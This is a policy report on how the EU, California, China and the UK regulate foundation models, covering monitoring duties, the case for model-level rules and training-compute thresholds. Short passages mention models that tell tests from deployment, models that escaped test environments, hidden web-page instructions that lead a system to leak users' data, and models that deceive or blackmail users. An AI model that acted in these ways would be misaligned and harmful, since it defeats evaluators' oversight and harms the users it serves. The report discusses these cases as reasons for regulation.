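# Regulating foundation models: duties to monitor, the UK Foundation Model Taskforce, and the move toward binding law

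## Foundation models and the ways a government can watch them

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on very large, broad datasets and that people can adapt to many tasks. The best known are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but others produce images or video, control robots, or predict the structure of proteins. Since 2023, the European Union, China and California have made rules for these models or the services that run on them, and the British government has set up a body to examine them. Much of what these governments ask for is monitoring, which means that someone must watch a model or its users and, in many cases, report what they find to a public authority.

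### Where the term comes from

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021 for any model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. More than 100 people, centred on a Stanford University research group, wrote the survey. Their examples included BERT, which Google uses in its search engine, and GPT-3, a text-writing model from OpenAI.

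The Stanford group that chose the term "foundation model" had considered other names. "Language model" was too narrow, because researchers were already applying the same methods to images, speech and protein sequences. "General-purpose model" described the range of uses but did not convey that such a model is unfinished and must be adapted before it does any particular job well. The word "foundation" was also a warning, because adapted models inherit the flaws of the model underneath, and the group wrote that they could not yet tell whether that foundation was trustworthy.

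### From the developer to the user

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect data, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, using software that adjusts the model's internal numbers, known as weights or parameters, whenever the output is wrong. Nobody needs to label the examples by hand, because developers can hide part of each one, such as a word in a sentence, and train the model to fill the gap. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

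The third stage, post-training, prepares the "base model" for use. Developers train it further on narrower material, which is what "fine-tuning" usually means, and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer verifies as correct. In the fourth stage, they join the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access, or a filter that blocks harmful requests. The result is an AI system, and the difference between a model and a system matters a good deal in law. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. The fifth stage is release, and the sixth is monitoring and updating. In practice, the stages overlap, and different companies may carry them out.

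Few organisations can pay for the early stages. In April 2023 the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity*, a briefing from advisers to the British government, cited estimates of $5 million to $12 million for training GPT-3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The two figures cover slightly different things, but the gap between them is too large for that to explain much of it.

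The supply chain starts with a small number of developers and widens quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* (2023), an explainer from a British research body, gives the example of Duolingo Max. OpenAI trained the model GPT-4, Duolingo built a language-learning product on it, and learners practise conversation with that product, perhaps without dealing with OpenAI. EU law has terms for most of these positions. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, OpenAI is the "provider" of the model and Duolingo is a "downstream provider". A school that used the product in its classes would be a "deployer". A learner at home has no label, because the definition of deployer excludes personal use.

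Developers supply foundation models to others in two main ways. With an application programming interface (API), the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls and other companies send requests over the internet. The developer can then log requests, refuse some and cut customers off. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run the model. The developer cannot recall the model, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and can run it where nobody is monitoring. A duty to monitor users is therefore practical for API access but close to unworkable for open-weight releases.

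### What the laws call these models

Legislators have not settled on the Stanford term. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers "general-purpose AI models". These are models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other products. For most purposes that is the same thing as a foundation model. The main difference is at the edge: the EU definition leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. An unreleased model in a laboratory can thus be a foundation model without yet being a general-purpose AI model in law. (The exception is narrower than it looks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some internal uses as placing on the market, for instance a process that is essential to a service for other people.)

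Most of the EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by use, so software for sorting job applicants' CVs counts as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, which connects their late addition with the rapid spread of generative AI.

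"Frontier model" means one of the most capable foundation models of its time. The Ada Lovelace Institute called the term contested in 2023, since there was no agreed way to measure which models qualify, and today's frontier models lose the title as better ones appear. California's legislature dealt with the measurement problem in its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than a fixed quantity of computing. A model that meets this definition therefore remains a frontier model under the law even after better ones appear, unless the legislature changes the definition. The law requires a state department to recommend updates every year.

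China's main rules from 2023 regulate a different unit, the "generative AI service". AGORA's translation of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) defines this as a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, regardless of the model's size or who trained it. A small company that put a chat window on somebody else's model would be a "provider" in China, whereas the EU's duties for general-purpose models would normally stay with the developer.

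Generative AI and foundation models overlap but are not the same. The AI Council's briefing treated foundation models as part of generative AI. Three months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute distinguished the two more carefully, noting that some generative tools are narrow, such as the image generators behind many photo filters. Conversely, a search engine can use a foundation model to help rank pages without generating anything for the reader.

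### Two kinds of surveillance

In discussions of AI rules, "surveillance" can mean that the state watches developers and their models, by demanding documents, running tests or sending inspectors. It can also mean that developers watch their own models and users, by logging requests, scanning outputs and suspending accounts. EU law also uses the term "market surveillance authority" for a regulator that checks whether products on sale meet the rules. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models itself, mainly through its AI Office. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, confirms that only the Commission has this power.

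Developers have their own reasons to monitor how their models are used. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how they combine safeguards in training, at release and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. Privacy is harder to protect when a law makes the developer monitor users for the state. China's Interim Measures do this openly by requiring a provider that discovers users engaging in illegal activity to act against them, keep the records and report to the authorities. The same Measures forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or illegally keeping identifying records. A provider has to satisfy both demands, and what it may collect and keep depends largely on other Chinese statutes.

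The EU's 2026 amendments contain a milder version. They ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, including systems whose makers failed to take reasonable precautions. The preamble suggests that providers who keep control of a system, for example by offering it through a website, could track and report misuse within the limits of privacy law. It also accepts that what is reasonable depends on how the provider released the system, including as open source.

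### Kinds of monitoring duty

A monitoring duty is a legal duty to watch a model, its use or its users, or to let the state do so. There are seven main kinds.

- Registration or notification: the developer tells an authority that a model or service exists. An EU provider has at most two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold.
- Documentation: the developer keeps a written account of how it built the model. Under the AI Act this covers training, testing and evaluation results, and the AI Office can ask to see it.
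- Testing before release: the developer looks for dangerous abilities or failures before customers get the model. California requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments no later than the release itself.
- Access for government testers: officials or their experts examine the model directly. Chinese providers must explain their models and training data to inspectors and give them technical help.
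- Monitoring after release: the developer collects evidence from real use and corrects what goes wrong. The AI Act's term for this, when it concerns AI systems, is "post-market monitoring".
- Incident reports: the developer notifies an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
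- Monitoring of users: the developer watches for misuse and acts on it, as in the Chinese rule on illegal activity.

In nearly all of these, the developer gathers the evidence about its own product. A government can gather its own evidence only through direct access, so the terms of that access matter a great deal, including the fact that British testers have relied on developers' consent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. It adds that models can now tell a test from real deployment more often than before. This strengthens the case for duties that continue after release, though these catch some problems only once they have reached the public.

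### Promises, guidance, codes and statutes

The same duty can appear in documents with very different legal force. The quickest way to judge a document's force is to check what happens to a company that ignores it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces. A company that breaks one may lose customers or damage its reputation, but a regulator cannot fine it for breaking the promise alone. Many safety practices began as voluntary commitments. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which are written plans for finding and limiting severe risks from their models. California's legislators acknowledged these plans in SB 53 but found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. The law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a developer that departs from its own plan can be breaking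 the law.

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models set out its reading of the AI Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. A company that disagrees with the guidelines may turn out to be right, but it should expect a dispute because the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A code of practice is more closely tied to the law. Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and following it is one accepted way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means and persuade the Commission that these are adequate. A signatory that abandons the code mainly loses this easier way to show compliance, and it could still be fined only if it breached the Act.

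A company that breaks a statutory rule faces consequences whether or not it agrees to them. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models. In California, the Attorney General enforces a civil penalty, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Chinese authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and serious violations can lead to criminal charges.

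### Timeline, 2021 to December 2026

- August 2021: Bommasani and colleagues introduce the term "foundation model".
- 24 April 2023: the British government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*.
- 15 August 2023: China's Interim Measures for generative AI services take effect.
- 1 August 2024: the EU's AI Act enters into force, with most duties to follow in stages.
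- 2 August 2025: the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect in California. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States; the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models begins.
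- December 2026: the EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material takes effect.

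## The argument for singling out foundation models

The EU and California place duties on the company that trains a foundation model, whatever its customers go on to do with it. Lawmakers more often regulate what people do with a technology, so the choice needs a justification. The usual one has five premises, although the last is really a conclusion from the others:

1. One model feeds many products, so a flaw in the model spreads.
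2. Some dangers come from the model's abilities and not from any one use.
3. Firms further down the supply chain cannot inspect or repair the model.
4. The few developers know far more about their models than the state does.
5. Oversight at the model therefore prevents harm that rules on uses would miss.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the strongest case for such rules. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They limited their argument to frontier models that could threaten public safety on a large scale, and gave three reasons why these models differ from other software.

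Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have improved suddenly. Some researchers think these jumps come from how the skills are measured, an objection the group discussed but did not find persuasive. Users also find new abilities after release, by attaching tools or asking a model to reason step by step. Safeguards are unreliable too, because people keep finding prompts that get round them. Models also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

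Rules for banks, hospitals and other sensitive sectors would not address some of the worst risks, because criminals and hostile governments are harder to regulate than those sectors. The group wanted safety standards, reports to a regulator and some means of enforcement, perhaps including licences.

In 2023 this was a precaution, and the group accepted that existing models did not yet seem to have such dangerous abilities. The situation has changed considerably since. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has written about recent incidents in which models escaped their developers' test environments, and describes the cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks of frontier models as "very much real".

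### Does a flaw in one model spread?

The clearest examples come from security. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page could trick the system into revealing its users' private data, and the same trick could work on every product built on it. This could do great damage even if the model has no especially dangerous abilities.

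*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also looked at more ordinary errors, comparing the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong answers to choose from, two models that both made a mistake picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company overlapped more, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

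The same researchers simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview their top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. So buying from a different supplier gives less protection than one might hope, and fixing one company's model would do little about an industry-wide weakness.

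Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm makes hiring worse. Suppose three applicants compete for two jobs, one at each of two firms, and every ranking of the applicants is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, a given applicant comes last and goes without a job in 2 of the 6 possible orders. If each firm has its own ranking, the applicant goes without a job in 12 of the 36 possible combinations. The chance is one in three in both cases, because one person always misses out. A shared algorithm may even make discrimination easier to find, since a single ranking explains all the outcomes.

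This does not contradict the simulation, which counted interviews rather than jobs. But it does show that the complaint that a flaw spreads is weaker than it sounds when the number of people who lose out stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the complaint is stronger if the shared algorithm is extremely biased against some group. With security flaws, the number of people harmed is not fixed, so a second product that fails adds to the harm from the first.

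### Is danger a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny this for most kinds of misuse. Their best example is phishing, where a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email can be ordinary because the harm is in the page, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails altogether. Biology raises a similar problem, because most of what a bioterrorist would ask about is general laboratory work. They conclude that defences belong mainly where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners.

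Safety engineers have long assessed systems for the setting in which they will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on frontier models usually ignores the setting. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from finance, where a developer can document known bias in its training data but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

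Anderljung and colleagues concede that risk often depends on context, and that an ability should count as dangerous only if access to it makes the risk significantly higher than it would otherwise be. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend nearly the same test, which they call "marginal risk". Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts. Narayanan and Kapoor cited work that found the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities but substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. The finding on vulnerabilities concerned much weaker models than today's, so it would be unwise to rely on it now.

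A direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, sensibly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the setting. Ball and Ramakrishnan identify cases where the model matters most, such as when it learns in training to deceive people. Its users will have little ability to notice, and they may be the victims. Regulating users makes little sense as a remedy for a model that blackmails them. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and said their argument applies less strongly to accidents and some other failures. The context objection is therefore strong against a rule that requires a model to recognise bad intentions, but fairly weak against one that requires a developer to check whether the model itself misbehaves.

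### Can firms further down the chain protect themselves?

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* argued that a small company could not guarantee that a model's developer had managed risk and quality properly, and would have to rely on the developer's good faith. According to Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, a group of AI researchers and more than 50 signatories went further in a 2023 brief, saying that nobody could effectively reduce the inherent risks of general-purpose AI models at the application level.

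A company that builds a product on a foundation model can add filters, restrict what the product does and test it on its own customers' problems. If the model is open-weight, the company can also retrain it. But it usually cannot find out how the developer chose the training data or which dangerous abilities the developer looked for.

So the premise supports dividing the duties, but dividing them is difficult. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the line between model and system is useful when it separates companies that can foresee and reduce different risks. If a law draws the line vaguely, a duty may fall on the wrong company, on two companies or on nobody. AI agents make this harder, because different companies may supply the model, its tools and its memory.

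### Who knows most, and who gains from that?

Few people dispute that developers know more than the state. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) says they also know more than their customers about such things as how the tests work, how training went and where the company has set its internal danger thresholds. The Cato Institute says existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks. Outsiders see least when a developer uses a model internally, and Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards should cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

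The gap is a good reason for reporting duties, but it also gives rise to the entrenchment objection. A state that depends on the leading companies for its expertise may end up with rules that suit those companies. Anderljung and colleagues list this among the dangers of their own proposal, and also warn that licences could concentrate power in the firms that hold them. By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than their challengers can, although this does not make the plans wrong.

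European industry associations have complained about the cost of regulation. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), with 33 signatories, asked the EU not to regulate new developers "out of existence", and said that a firm of 50 people could face costs of well over €300,000 to bring one AI-enabled product to market. But that figure is for a company that sells a product containing AI, and such a company may not have trained the model. The figure could equally support moving some duties from that company to the model's developer.

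In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small firms, welcomed light treatment for start-ups but wanted rules for the large, dominant providers, which would otherwise pass the work of compliance to their customers. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a rule limited to models costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train would automatically exempt small developers. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* observes that challengers might struggle to catch the market leaders even without new rules.

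The entrenchment objection is therefore strong against licences but much weaker against reporting duties that only a few very large companies bear. The objection that the industry would capture its regulator is harder to answer. One proposal, in Lawfare, is a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A government agency would supervise it, and developers could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Whether this would keep the industry from controlling its own regulator depends on governance details that nobody has yet tried on AI.

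The law can also change how much developers choose to learn about their models. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that builds a very good test of criminal misuse may discover a danger it cannot remove, and might prefer not to find out. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that a law applying only to models with proven dangerous properties would reward developers for not looking for them.

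### A biased hiring tool and a model that helps with cyberattacks

Suppose an employer uses software built on a foundation model to rank job applications, and the software marks down older applicants. Now suppose a criminal uses the same model to find a security flaw in a hospital's computer system and break in.

| | Biased hiring tool | Help with cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on uses | Catches it. The regulator can identify the employer and compare who gets interviews. | Mostly misses it. The criminal ignores the rule, though hospitals can have a duty to strengthen their defences. |
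| Rule on models | Catches part of it. The developer can report known bias but cannot foresee every employer's use. | Catches it if the developer tests for the ability before release and adds safeguards that work. |
| Rule on developers | Catches little, unless the developer also sells the hiring tool. | Catches it in the same way, and can also cover theft of the model and its use inside the company. |

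The hiring case supports the approach in Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), which by default would govern applications through each sector's existing laws. But rules on uses are not always less burdensome. House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and most business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect somebody's access to things such as jobs, loans and insurance. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small business might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

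The cyberattack case favours rules on models, with the large exception of open-weight models, whose users the developer cannot monitor. Anderljung and colleagues regard open release as a public good in general, but suggest holding back the most capable models until somebody can show that release is safe, much as security researchers keep a flaw secret while companies repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That rule would cover cloud companies, but not a criminal with a private copy, so the argument for regulating open-weight models themselves holds mainly before release. Anderljung and colleagues also say that if millions of people could afford to train dangerous models, the effort should probably shift to regulating uses and building defences.

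Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue for an even wider approach that covers the markets AI developers rely on. Developers take data from websites and data brokers, train models on rented cloud computers and reach the public through search engines and app stores. The US never dealt with the problems in those markets, and a law about models alone would leave them in place.

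### The European dispute of 2023

The EU debated whether to single out foundation models while it was negotiating the AI Act. The first draft sorted AI systems by use. *A law for foundation models* criticised this approach as too static for a technology that can do many things and learn new ones. By autumn 2023, the European Parliament wanted duties for all developers of foundation models. The Spanish government, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, was working on a tiered plan with stricter rules for more powerful models.

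In November France, Germany and Italy objected. Their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), said that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead of what they called "un-tested norms", and they wanted no separate tier for stronger models. Developers would face no sanctions at first, but could if they repeatedly broke the codes and did not correct the breaches. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's commentary, attributed the change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies, and DW, the German broadcaster, named Aleph Alpha as one of the firms the governments hoped to protect. A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push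 for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

The three governments were less opposed to singling out foundation models than their slogan implies. Their plan required a "model card" for every foundation model, listing its capabilities, its limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. An AI governance body could have checked the cards. This requirement makes sense only if developers hold information that other people need. The main dispute was over enforcement and extra duties for the strongest models.

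The governments lost on both points. The Commission proposed a compromise that weakened the rules but kept the tiers. The final Act has binding duties for model providers, fines, and further duties for models with systemic risk. Codes remained as one way to show compliance. This outcome shows only that the argument succeeded politically. The Commission could not fine a model provider until August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the duties prevent harm that rules on uses would have missed.

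### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that both sides chose the wrong target. They object to rules on models partly because they consider training compute a poor proxy for danger, and partly because many risks do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models that together can do more than one large model. It might also use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. A rule about the properties of one model would not address these risks well.

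Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as organisations, as the US already does with many financial firms. They think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing broadly capable AI.

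A spending test is easier to apply than a technical one and would spare start-ups, but it would miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) finds that governing developers has merit but works poorly for open-weight models and scattered development, and that licences could favour incumbents. It recommends using the approach as a foundation and adding more targeted rules.

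Legislators can also combine model-based and developer-based rules, as California did in SB 53. The law applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but its main duties fall on large developers. New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and all three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

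## Deciding which models are covered

A law for powerful, general models needs a test that a company can apply to a model, preferably before paying to train it. The EU and California both start by counting the arithmetic operations used in training, which consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications on decimal numbers. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute. A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law presumes that a model needs extra oversight. Laws write these numbers as powers of ten, so 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as much.

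### The thresholds and where they come from

The EU has two thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower one, 10²³ FLOP, to identify general-purpose AI models. A model above it normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model could qualify with less than 10²³.

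The Commission chose this figure because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters, the size that the AI Act's preamble associates with generality. Its draft had proposed 10²², based partly on models that universities and non-profits had trained for research. The Commission later considered those models unrepresentative.

The higher threshold is in the Act itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. It is therefore classed as having systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

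A developer can try to rebut this presumption when it notifies the Commission, but the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards will not help its case, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission's standard for "most advanced" rises as the leading models improve, so a model just above the 10²⁵ threshold should have a better case each year.

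In the United States, the usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations of training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above that threshold, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then used 10²⁶ in SB 53, which counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law defines "large frontier developers" as those that also have annual gross revenue above $500 million.

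China's Interim Measures contain no such number because they regulate public services, not models. A service must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if it can influence public opinion or mobilise people. These duties can therefore both apply to a small chatbot but not to a huge model that a research institute keeps for its own use.

### Working out a model's total

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

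FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two as the token passes forward through the model and about four more as the training software calculates how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

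| Test | Legal source | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose: over 10²³ and a suitable kind of output | Commission guidelines, 2025 | Covered | Covered |
| EU, presumed systemic risk: over 10²⁵ | AI Act, Article 51 | Not covered | Covered |
| US federal reporting: over 10²⁶ | Executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Not covered | Not covered |
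| California: over 10²⁶, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered |
| China: a public service, with more duties if it can influence opinion | Interim Measures, 2023 | Depends on the service | Depends on the service |

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If Nvidia's H100 chips run at half their top speed, as the Commission assumes in one example, training the larger model takes about 20 million chip-hours, or six weeks on 20,000 chips. The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of up to 30%.

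The number of parameters alone is an unreliable guide to whether a model exceeds the lower EU compute threshold. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and leaves it below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and puts it above the threshold.

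### When a customer becomes a provider

Many companies adapt somebody else's model, and the AI Act does not specify when they become providers themselves. Under the Commission's guideline, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that retrained every parameter would need 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, a third of the original data. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens, which is still a lot of text, would use 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, or less than 0.1% of the original compute. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

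If the original developer keeps its figures secret and a company cannot find out or estimate the original total, the company must use a third of the legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the true total would be 2.1 × 10²⁴, so the fallback of 3.3 × 10²² is 63 times stricter. The company could cross it with about 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion, and it seems odd that the original developer's secrecy could make another company a provider.

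A company that crosses the threshold normally has to document only its own changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the extra duties apply.

SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed threshold instead. In the version that the California State Assembly analysed, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP produced a new covered model, however much computing the original had used. The Commission preferred a fraction because the same amount of new data takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat models of different sizes unequally.

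### Models that are hard to count

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model may gain much of the larger one's ability, but the Commission's guidelines do not count the larger model's training compute towards the small model's total. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally covered distillation explicitly, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The law firm Davis Polk describes an amended definition that relies on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as California's.

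Synthetic data is training material that one model generates for another. If the data is private, the Commission counts the computing used to generate it, including samples that the developer discards. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer selects the best 1 trillion as part of the 70-billion-parameter model's training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total rises from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the EU's higher threshold. If somebody had already published the same text, the developer could leave out the extra 8 × 10²⁴, and an identical model would fall below the threshold.

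A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion for each token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure. The Commission offers the simple formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other models, the developer has to count the operations actually performed, so a company can stay below the threshold by choosing a more efficient design.

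Reasoning models improve their answers by computing for longer after receiving a question. This extra computation does not count as training compute, although the training that teaches them to reason does when it changes their parameters. Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 from its test scores, because the extra computation while answering had raised the scores.

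Another gap is that the Commission's count of computing power leaves out experiments that help a model only through what people learn from them. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the big AI companies use a lot of computing power on experiments to find better training methods, and xAI's Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller rivals even though it had been trained on more data than any other model. The exclusion makes the accounting manageable, but it omits work that may explain a good part of a model's ability.

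As training gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate in two ways. Cheaper chips let more companies reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold covers models that are no longer exceptional. Better methods also let developers achieve the same capability with less compute, so a model below the threshold today may be more dangerous than one that was above it in 2023.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

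In 2024, Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at the company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that governments' compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models were increasingly outperforming larger ones. She recommended adjusting the thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

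In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using training compute to decide which models are covered. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and developers can easily estimate compute before training begins. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use it as an initial filter to pick out models for a closer look, but not as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

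These positions are closer than they sound. Hooker's criticism applies best to a fixed number that decides a model's status by itself. The EU's higher threshold creates only a presumption, so the criticism applies less to it than to California's. There, 10²⁶ is part of the definition, and a developer cannot avoid it by arguing that its model is harmless.

Epoch AI's work gives some support to both sides. Its estimates of training compute from test scores alone were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so compute and ability are clearly related. But an error of that size matters a lot near a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but Epoch's method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put it above the EU threshold. The method also left out older, less efficient models, and including them would have made the relationship look weaker.

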